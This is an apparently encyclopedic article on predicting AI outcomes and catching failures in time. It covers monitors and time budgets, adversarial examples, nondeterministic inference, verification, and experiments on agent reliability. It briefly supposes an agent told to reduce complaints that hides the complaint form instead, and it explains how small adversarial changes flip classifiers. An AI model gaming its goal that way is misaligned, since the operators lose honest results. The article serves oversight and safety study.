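# Predicting what AI systems will do and reacting in time when they fail

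## Predicting an outcome and reacting in time

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which people can tell beforehand how its work will turn out, such as whether a self-driving car will arrive safely or whether a customer-service program will refund the right amount. People cannot predict every failure, so those who run a system also need a way to notice a failure and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. Both problems are older than AI, but deep learning, the technique behind most current AI systems, makes them harder because no programmer writes the rules that the finished system follows and because many such systems act faster than a person can follow.

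Deep learning produces neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, often billions, and training consists of nudging those numbers until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each fragment that might come next; a program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can bring different answers. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. It can look up an order, write to a customer and pay out money, and the result of each step becomes input to the next. (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international vocabulary standard numbered 22989, uses "AI agent" more broadly, for any automated entity that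 senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals.)

A network's behavior in a given situation thus depends heavily on its training examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, describes two problems with training data. If the data leave out an important case, the model is incorrect, and adding more examples can make it worse because common cases may crowd out rare but real ones. A network can therefore be right nearly all the time and still fail in a situation that nobody had identified as dangerous.

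### Three things one might predict

The hardest thing to forecast is the exact output, such as every word of a reply or every turn of the steering wheel. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) regard this as impractical and often unnecessary. They distinguish two sources of difficulty, and forecasting a car's full path involves a great deal of both. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that further study cannot remove, such as a sudden manoeuvre by another driver. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited information or limited modelling, and better data or tools can reduce it.

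A system's average success rate is far easier to predict than the outcome of a single task. Developers can run the system on many tasks, count the successes, and expect about the same rate on similar tasks. They can also forecast a language model's average performance before training it, from the computing power, data and number of adjustable values they plan to use. But a passenger about to set off into the mountains can't tell from an average whether that particular journey will go well.

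For that, the passenger needs an instance-level prediction, which is a forecast for one particular case. It predicts a validity indicator, a measurable property of the outcome such as success or safety, where the outcome is whatever follows from the system's output in use. Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, so comparing averages would not help a buyer choose between them, but they fail in different conditions. Car A's failures can be predicted almost entirely from how winding the road is, and car B's from fog. Predicting failures in cars C and D requires both facts. For E and F, no simple rule based on fog and bends works, and a forecaster would need a far more complicated one, if one exists.

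Suppose, for simplicity, that each journey either succeeds or fails. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score: take the stated probability, subtract the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), square the difference, and average over all cases. Lower is better. Someone who knows only the average will state 0.625 before every journey and can expect a score of 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.234. With car A, someone who first looks at the road can do much better, stating a high probability for straight roads and a low one for winding roads. With E or F, the same look may gain nothing. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a definition of unpredictability, Q, as the lowest expected loss that any forecaster in a given family can reach:

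Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the case, s is the system, and u is the user. V is the validity indicator, and v is the value it takes. The forecaster's stated probability is p̂, S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, and F is the family of forecasters that one has the resources to build and run. Unpredictability therefore depends on F. For example, a car may be unpredictable to a passenger with a weather report but quite predictable to an engineer with the car's test records.

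An average success rate also changes when conditions change. A simplified car B, for example, succeeds in clear weather and fails in fog. If 37.5% of journeys meet fog, it succeeds on 62.5% of them; in a month when 60% meet fog, it succeeds on 40%. Engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those the system now meets. The shift makes the old average badly wrong, but the forecast for a single journey ("fine unless foggy") is as good as before. The operator can write that forecast into the car's operating conditions, the stated range of inputs and circumstances in which people may use it, and not send the car out in fog. Other shifts, such as a first snowfall, could make both the average and the single-journey forecast wrong.

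A system can be predictable without being good. Zhou and colleagues also consider a language model that sorts complaints into five departments. A sorter that is always right is perfectly predictable, and so is one that is always wrong, because a forecaster can be correct about either every time. Zhou and colleagues give less convincing figures for sorters between these extremes. They define predictability here as the chance that the best forecaster correctly predicts whether the sorter will be right, and they give a sorter that picks departments at random a predictability of 0.20. But that sorter is wrong four times in five, so a forecaster who always answered "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time.

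A forecaster can have high raw accuracy without knowing anything about the individual case, so researchers also measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates successes from failures. Someone who gives the random sorter a 20% chance of being right on every complaint is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Experiments can test whether a forecaster can have both for real systems.

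The official definition is looser than any of this. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 22989, quotes the standard's definition of predictability as the property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted the phrase from a definition about the processing of personal data. The definition is weak as a requirement because it doesn't specify which assumptions, how reliable they must be, or for which stakeholders. It also concerns the output, while most stakeholders care about the outcome. Zhou and colleagues change "output" to "outcome" when they cite it, without noting the change.

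Users have an even looser notion of predictability. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) examines how well users *feel* they can predict a system, and one participant expected the same input always to produce the same output. That is consistency, the degree to which a system gives the same result when someone repeats a task. Consistency is useful, but a complaint sorter can be completely consistent and still make mistakes, for example by sending every complaint to department four.

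### Surprising outputs, predictable outcomes

Anyone can predict the output of that sorter, but the outcome can still be hard to predict. To predict whether the sorter will be right about a particular complaint, one has to work out where the complaint belongs, which is the problem the sorter was supposed to solve.

The opposite combination, in which the outcome is predictable but the details are not, is more useful. A passenger does not know where the car will brake or which lane it will take, but nearly all the possible routes end at the same destination. A validity indicator groups many different outputs together, so predicting it mostly does not require knowing which of them will occur. People who ask a language model for a marketing speech may want wording they would never have thought of, but they would like to know beforehand whether the speech will avoid giving offence and whether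 it will sell the product.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described checkers programs that clearly outplayed their programmers after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen. A programmer playing such a program could not have predicted its next move but could reasonably have predicted losing the game.

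Lumping outcomes together works only if the indicator covers what people care about and the forecast arrives in time to be useful. Someone can make the forecast before the system runs, or judge the output before it takes effect. Judging a finished output is easier, as Zhou and colleagues note, but it requires running the system and does not suit every application. An agent that pays out money as it works leaves no pause between output and outcome unless somebody builds one in, so once a payment starts, people can only react.

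### The time budget

Three intervals decide whether a reaction comes soon enough. The detection delay runs from the start of the failure to the alarm. The response time runs from the alarm to the moment the harmful activity has stopped. The time to harm runs from the start of the failure to damage that nobody can undo or accept. The condition for success is

detection delay + response time < time to harm.

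Car makers have an established version of this budget. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers can record definitely when a fault occurred, but use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The interval is therefore often the least certain number in the budget.

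In a hypothetical example, an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds, and a fault makes the agent pay out a wrong refund of €40 every two seconds. The shop cannot recover the money, and it sets the threshold for harm at 100 wrong refunds, a loss of €4,000. The time to harm is then 200 seconds.

The shop could install a monitor, a separate mechanism that watches a running system for signs of failure. The monitor compares new refunds with the order records every ten seconds and raises an alarm at the first mismatch. A second program then needs four seconds to withdraw the agent's access to the payment system. After that, refunds wait in a queue and no money moves. This is a safe state, a condition in which operators can leave the system without further harm. Or the shop could rely on an employee who checks the refund log once an hour and needs five minutes to understand the problem and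 switch the agent off.

| Arrangement | Detection delay | Response time | Total | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check, worst case | 10 s | 4 s | 14 s | 7 | €280 |
| Hourly look, average case | 30 min | 5 min | 35 min | 1,050 | €42,000 |
| Hourly look, worst case | 60 min | 5 min | 65 min | 1,950 | €78,000 |

More frequent looks would not rescue the second arrangement, since the five minutes of response alone exceed 200 seconds. An employee who stared at the log all day would still be too late, unless the shop gave her a button that stops the agent first and lets her work out the cause afterwards. The shop can also lengthen the time to harm. If it limits the agent to one refund a minute, the hundredth wrong refund comes after 100 minutes, and even the hourly look is in time. (Guaranteeing that an automatic response meets its deadline is an engineering problem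 of its own.)

The monitor will still miss any refund that matches an order but goes to a customer who never returned the goods. The shop then has to rely on the hourly review to find the error, since customers seldom report being overpaid.

### Less foresight, more to catch

In an article based on a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener disputed the common reassurance that people can step in at any time because they build the machines. He granted that people may in principle come to understand whatever a machine does, but they may understand it only long after the machine has finished. Because human action is slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". For example, a car may already have hit the wall by the time its driver sees the danger and reacts.

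Wiener also saw that intervening in time requires information as well as the power to act. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles, but he cannot stand up without information about the position of his body. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late. In the time budget, a quick response cannot make up for a long detection delay. Slower failures can have the same problem. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

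These arguments and illustrations are not backed by measurements, and the learning machines Wiener described played board games. His remedy was for human understanding to develop in step with the machine's performance. The refund monitor suggests a simpler remedy, since it is fast enough and requires almost no understanding of the agent. But somebody had to think of the mismatch it checks for, so Wiener's worry still applies to failures that nobody has described in advance.

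When people can predict fewer failures, they have to catch more of them as they happen, and do so more reliably. Suppose cars A and E each make 1,000 journeys, again counting every journey as a success or a failure. Each car will fail on about 375. The dispatcher of car A can look at the map and refuse the winding routes, which prevents most of those failures, though some passengers must find another way home. The dispatcher of car E has no simple basis for refusing one journey rather than another, so all 375 failures happen on the road, and something must catch each of them in time. If an emergency stop succeeds in nine cases out of ten, about 38 journeys end in harm. To reduce that to about four, it would have to succeed in 99 cases out of 100.

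Failures that are hard to predict are also harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues warn that a human driver on standby can make things worse if he cannot tell far enough ahead when the car will need him. A forecast of fog on the pass gives him minutes to prepare, but an alarm in the fog may give him only a second or two. Drawing up a time budget is also harder, because estimating the time to harm requires some idea of what the failure will look like. The estimate is easy for a stream of small refunds. But if the agent can also delete the shop's only copy of its customer database with one command, the time to harm is close to zero and no alarm is fast enough, so the shop has to foresee that command or make it impossible.

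## Why theory says neural networks are hard to predict

A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary refund program in code. An engineer can read there that the program pays only if the goods came back within 30 days, compare that with the shop's policy, and find many mistakes before the program runs. A neural network has no written rules like these to read, and nobody specifies the right behaviour for every case missing from its training examples.

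### Many networks fit the same examples

Developers usually check a trained network on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. A high score is evidence that the network will do well on average on similar cases, but it doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same held-out score. The paper compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which many solutions can satisfy equally well.

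Suppose the shop trains a network to spot fraudulent refund claims, and in its records every fraudster had both a new account and a mismatched delivery address, while no honest customer had either. A network that looks only at account age gets a perfect score on these records, and so does one that looks only at the address. If fraudsters then start buying old accounts, the network that checks addresses still catches them, but the one that checks account age misses them all. Which network the shop gets may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values.

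D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training networks that differed only in such arbitrary choices. They then ran stress tests, which probe one kind of behaviour with specially designed inputs, for example by adding noise to images or comparing results between groups of patients. Networks with nearly equal held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

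Misleading training data would not explain those differences, because it should mislead every network in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were correlated with cancer in the training images, so any network trained for the best score would tend to use them. With underspecification, the training procedure may be able to produce a network that works well in use, but developers can't tell from the held-out score whether they got one.

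These experiments are from 2020 and used older kinds of network than today's large language models, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of network. D'Amour and colleagues suggest testing explicitly for each behaviour the application needs, and they found that training for such behaviour need not lower the held-out score. But as with the refund monitor, this only helps with problems that somebody has already thought of.

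### Small changes that add up

Even a network with the right general behaviour can react strongly to a change too small to see. The simplest classifier shows how. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get a score, w·x, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. If each input changes by a small amount ηᵢ, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, ignoring signs, the score rises by

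w·η = ε m n.

The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, the score can move by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, that is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%.

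Random noise moves the score far less, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m = 0.01 and each of the n inputs moves by ε = 1/255 in a random direction, the score typically moves by ε m √n, or about 0.015. The linear argument is therefore mainly a warning about people who search for the worst possible change, and much less about accidental noise such as dust on a lens. The classifier's answer also flips only if the original score was close enough to zero. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small change can be enough to flip a linear classifier's answer when the score is small compared with the norm (overall length) of the weight vector.

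Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of its range, which left the digits readable to people. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. A network of the same kind trained on both normal and altered digits got 17.9% of the altered ones wrong, but it was still very confident in its wrong answers.

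Researchers dispute whether linearity is why deep networks have this weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output changes less linearly between a normal image and its adversarial version than it does in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear argument. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews rival explanations. One is that the altered images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to tell categories apart but that a tiny change can disturb. The cause matters for finding a cure, but deep networks are hard to predict whatever it is, because small changes across many inputs can have a large effect and these networks do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues add that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary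 training does not require it to.

### Rounding and server load

A language model's output can change even when its input stays the same. Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

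This matters when a language model picks its next token, or fragment of text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the pick. Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token, the same question often gets different answers. A common explanation was that a graphics processor has many cores working at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish.

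In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He shows that this explanation mostly misses the cause. With the usual language model software, the order in which cores finish does not affect the sums, so an identical set of requests gives an identical result. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size depends on how busy the server is. The software may split a long sum between several cores when the batch is small, to keep them all working, and leave the whole sum to one core when the batch is large. This changes the order of addition and therefore slightly changes the rounding, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

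He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When He made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This change slowed the computation. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version, built into a widely used serving program, cut the extra time from about 62% to 34%.

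Computing with more digits also makes a model's answers more reproducible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the answers that a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) gave to mathematics problems on different computing set-ups. More than 90% of the answers diverged at some point with a common 16-bit number format, compared with only 2.2% with 32 bits. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and Zhou kept the hardware the same and switched between two 16-bit formats. This changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test.

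Du and colleagues also looked at which tokens flipped. This depended mostly on how close the top two tokens' scores were, compared with how far rounding pushed them together or apart. The rounding error accumulated over 22 layers did not distinguish the steps that flipped from those that didn't. When they redid the last layer's calculation in 32 bits only for close scores, exact agreement rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) emphasizes the early layers more, where it found that a small disturbance either dies out or grows rapidly. The two findings are compatible, since a disturbance has to persist through the early layers before it can affect which of two close tokens is chosen at the end.

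This source of unpredictability is the easiest to remove, if the operator accepts the extra computing time. It may also matter less than one would expect from the number of different texts. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both answers were right. Experiments that repeat whole tasks can show how often the outcome changes along with the text.

### Errors over many steps

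A language model reads its own output as it writes, so one changed token can alter everything after it. Likewise, if an agent opens the wrong customer's order in step 3, it starts step 4 with the wrong order.

The simplest calculation treats the steps as independent. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of runs, or about 37%. For 90% of runs to finish all 100 steps without a failure, the agent could fail on only about one step in 950.

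But steps are rarely independent. Some tasks are harder than others, so failures tend to cluster in the same runs. Agents can also notice and fix some of their errors. The following figures are hypothetical. In each row, the agent at first gets 99% of steps right on average.

| How failures occur | 100-step runs that end without an unrepaired failure |
|---|---|
| Independently, with no repair | 37% |
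| Half the tasks have no failures; in the other half, 2% of steps fail | 57% |
| One task in 100 fails at every step, the rest at none | 99% |
| Independently, but the agent repairs nine failures in ten | 90% |

The same average success rate per step is thus compatible with almost any success rate for the whole task. An error can also cause further errors, as when choosing the wrong order leads to the wrong amount and then to a letter to the wrong customer. These later errors make the first one more harmful, but no more likely.

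To repair a mistake, an agent needs some sign that a step went wrong and a way to undo it. When a command fails with an error message, the agent can see the failure and usually has nothing to undo. If the agent issues a wrong refund and the shop's monitor misses it, the agent gets no sign of the mistake, and the shop can't recover the money.

Some researchers use chaos theory to describe how small differences grow. In a chaotic system, paths that start almost identically separate exponentially. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in the internal states of language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) examines loops that feed a model's output back to it as continuous numbers instead of as a chosen token. Small rounding differences shrank in loops that settled into a repeating cycle and grew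 in chaotic ones.

The same work tested whether the other requests in a batch could change the answers to addition problems. At a setting where two models got 90 and 96 of 96 problems right, the batch changed no answers. In an exploratory test on 128 new problems, it changed 47% of a small model's answers. This fell to 0.8% when the researchers stopped each step's rounding difference from passing to the next, so most of the changes came from feedback between steps rather than the rounding in any single step. Ordinary language models have some protection from this feedback that these loops lack, because choosing a token discards any difference too small to change the choice.

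### What no general checker can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. So no program can correctly predict from code, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever do something harmful.

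Suppose a checker could decide for any program whether it ever pays a refund. If we add a line that pays a refund to the end of a program that has nothing to do with refunds, the new program pays one exactly when the original program finishes. The checker could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for all programs.

The theorem is about a single checker for all programs, so it doesn't rule out proving things about a particular program. A single pass through a neural network always ends after a known number of operations, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given size, so in principle someone could test every input. The same applies to an agent with limits on its steps, its memory and the length of everything it reads.

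In practice, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker which can only submit texts and look at the results may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

To get around this, it recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a structure that a checker can use, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar. A refund agent that accepts an order number and one of twenty reasons is much easier to check than one that reads letters. Another idea is to limit how strongly the network can react to any change in its input, which would also help against adversarial examples. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such a limit would prevent a language model from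 making the sharp distinctions it needs to carry out exact procedures.

### How far verification reaches

A checker does not have to try inputs one by one if it can reason about the network's formula. This is verification: a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the task as

for all x in X: Φ(x) is not in S.

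Here Φ is the network, X is the set of inputs, and S is the set of unsafe outputs. For example, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 per pixel, and S might contain every incorrect label.

Many networks use a simple unit, the ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). Once a program checking the network knows which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear and easy to analyze. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and the number of cases the program has to explore can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs (*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, 2018). Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for all such networks would also give a fast method for a huge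 class of other problems, for which nobody has found one. Their verification program, also called Reluplex, postpones the split into cases for as long as it can, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier programs could.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real cases are easier. If a ReLU's input lies between 2 and 5 for every image in the set, that ReLU is always on, and the checker needn't consider the case where it is off. The most successful programs calculate such limits through the whole network and split into cases only where the limits are too loose. Some are complete, meaning they will settle every case given enough time. Most programs for larger networks are sound but incomplete, meaning they should never certify something false but may fail to reach an answer.

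The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each problem, a program had to prove that a network had a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The second-placed program, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108.

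| Problems | Size of network | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Sorting of sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | 123 of 200 |

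The aircraft problems show the progress best. When Katz and colleagues used them to test Reluplex, some took days or did not finish. In 2026 three programs solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each. The competition also included 100 artificial networks that encode logic puzzles of the kind used to prove problems NP-hard, and the winner solved all of those too. NP-hardness concerns how solving time grows with the size of the problem, so some puzzles of moderate size can still be solved quickly.

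How hard a network is to verify depends on the calculations it uses as well as its size. The vision transformers have far fewer parameters than VGG-16, but their attention layers, which weigh the parts of an input against each other, involve more complicated calculations than ReLUs. Most language models are also transformers. Ladner and colleagues' figures also depend on which problems the organizers accepted. The vision-transformer set leaves out problems that a simple method could prove, so 123 of 200 understates success on ordinary problems. It also leaves out problems with a known counterexample, so it would seldom expose a false proof. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but elsewhere in the main track it received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

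A proof also covers only its stated set of inputs. For the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, a property can cover a wide range of flight situations. For VGG-16, it covers small changes to one picture and guarantees nothing about other pictures. In the sentence problems, the proofs cover a small classifier that receives each sentence as 30 numbers, but not the separate language model that produces those numbers. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold on the computer that runs the network, because that computer rounds its numbers.

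*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified limits on how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. These limits apply only to small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. Proving that an agent built on a current model will never delete a database would require much stronger results.

An operator who cannot get a proof can still test a system on a sample of cases to estimate how often it fails. None of these theorems rules this out, although sampling has its own statistical limits.

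### Predicting a system smarter than its predictor

Another argument for unpredictability is that an agent may be computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose course nobody can work out faster than by running it. Even if so, the shop can run the agent on a day's claims using a copy of its database, and check the result before any money moves. This rehearsal is useful only if the real run meets the same inputs, and even then a change in server load could change a token in the agent's output.

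People may also be able to predict the large-scale result of an irreducible process without its details. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They constructed coarser grids that reproduce the large-scale behaviour and are easier to predict. Their result does not establish that neural networks have such a simplified version, and researchers would need experiments to find out whether a particular system has one.

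*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict every decision the system makes, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

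The proof's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. Someone with a second copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy, even if they couldn't work them out unaided. The proof is stronger for a person who has to rely on thought alone, but even then it rules out only perfect prediction. A weak chess player can predict some of a grandmaster's moves, such as when only one move is legal, and Yampolskiy says his result allows statistical forecasts that do better than chance.

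It also leaves room for predicting outcomes. Like the programmers of Wiener's checkers machine, the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they could expect it to play to win. Yampolskiy quotes writers on AI safety who call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The term means that as a system becomes more capable, people become less sure of its actions and more sure that it will reach its goal.

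Yampolskiy answers that there are countless ways to reach a goal, and most of them have bad side effects. This is a strong objection to predicting only success, because a forecast has to cover the side effects too. In chess, only winning matters, and the rules limit what can happen on the way. But a shop that tells an agent to reduce complaints may be able to predict that complaints will fall, but not whether the agent will solve customers' problems or hide the complaint form.

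Yampolskiy concludes from all this that "100% safe AI" is impossible. That doesn't follow from unpredictable actions alone, because people can sometimes limit what a system does without predicting it. If the payment system accepts only one refund a minute, the shop knows that at most 60 will go out in an hour, whatever the agent decides. This guarantee depends on the agent having no other way to move money, which would be the hardest assumption to check for the agents Yampolskiy discusses that win by means people did not imagine.

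## Experiments that repeat tasks and forecast results

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks several times to find out how often outcomes change between runs. They recorded whether each attempt succeeded, what it cost and how confident the agent was afterwards.

### Five attempts at each task

The agents ran on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks with known answers. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 questions from GAIA. Most people can answer GAIA's questions, but an agent needs several steps, such as finding a web page, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. A second program simulates the customer, and the agent looks up bookings, changes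 flights and pays refunds under the airline's rules. An attempt succeeds if the booking database ends in the correct state.

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the remaining 26. The faulty tasks had affected more than the success rate. An agent that solves a task and gets marked wrong also looks overconfident, and calibration improved clearly once those tasks were gone.

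Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where they could, so for those models the differences between runs came from causes such as rounding and server load. (Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do not offer that setting.) The team then repeated the tasks with three kinds of disturbance:

- A language model rewrote each request in five ways with the same meaning, adding the typos and abbreviations of real users, as in "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
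- Tools failed with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out or returning a server error.
- Data arrived in a different format, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and some fields had new names.

### What an 80% success rate can mean

If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

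Running each task several times can distinguish agents that have the same average success rate. For example, two hypothetical agents could both average 80%. The first has an 80% chance of success in every run of every task, and its runs are independent. The second always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | 80% chance at every task | Always solves 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
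| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| At least one success in five runs ("pass@5") | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five runs ("pass^5") | 33% | 80% |

The first agent's pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵. Pass@5 is a fair measure for a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works. An airline issuing a refund can't make five attempts and keep the right one, so pass^5 is closer to what it needs. The second agent is also easier to manage, because after a round of tests the airline knows which tasks to give to its staff, much as the dispatcher of car A knows which roads to avoid.

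With only five runs per task, the score is somewhat too high. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck, and its average score over many tasks is about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Even an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.20. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the score is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate a long-run rate. An earlier version of the formula produced scores that were too low because it gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree.

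Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The score means little without the success rate, because even the weakest agent on the dashboard, which succeeds in only 16.7% of runs, scores 0.80.

Surprisingly, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. But some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. The team gives this explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

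Agents also varied in how they worked. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, for example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. It scored 0.69 for consistent use of resources, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 37% of the mean. This variation would matter to an operator who audits the steps or pays by the token, even if every answer were right.

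### Rephrased requests and failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, by retrying or by reading dates correctly in their new form, and many scores were close to 1.

Rewording the request hurt performance more. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 on GAIA, so it lost almost a third of its successes when the same question was worded differently. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. Rewording generally mattered less on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a different web search and lead the agent further and further from the answer.

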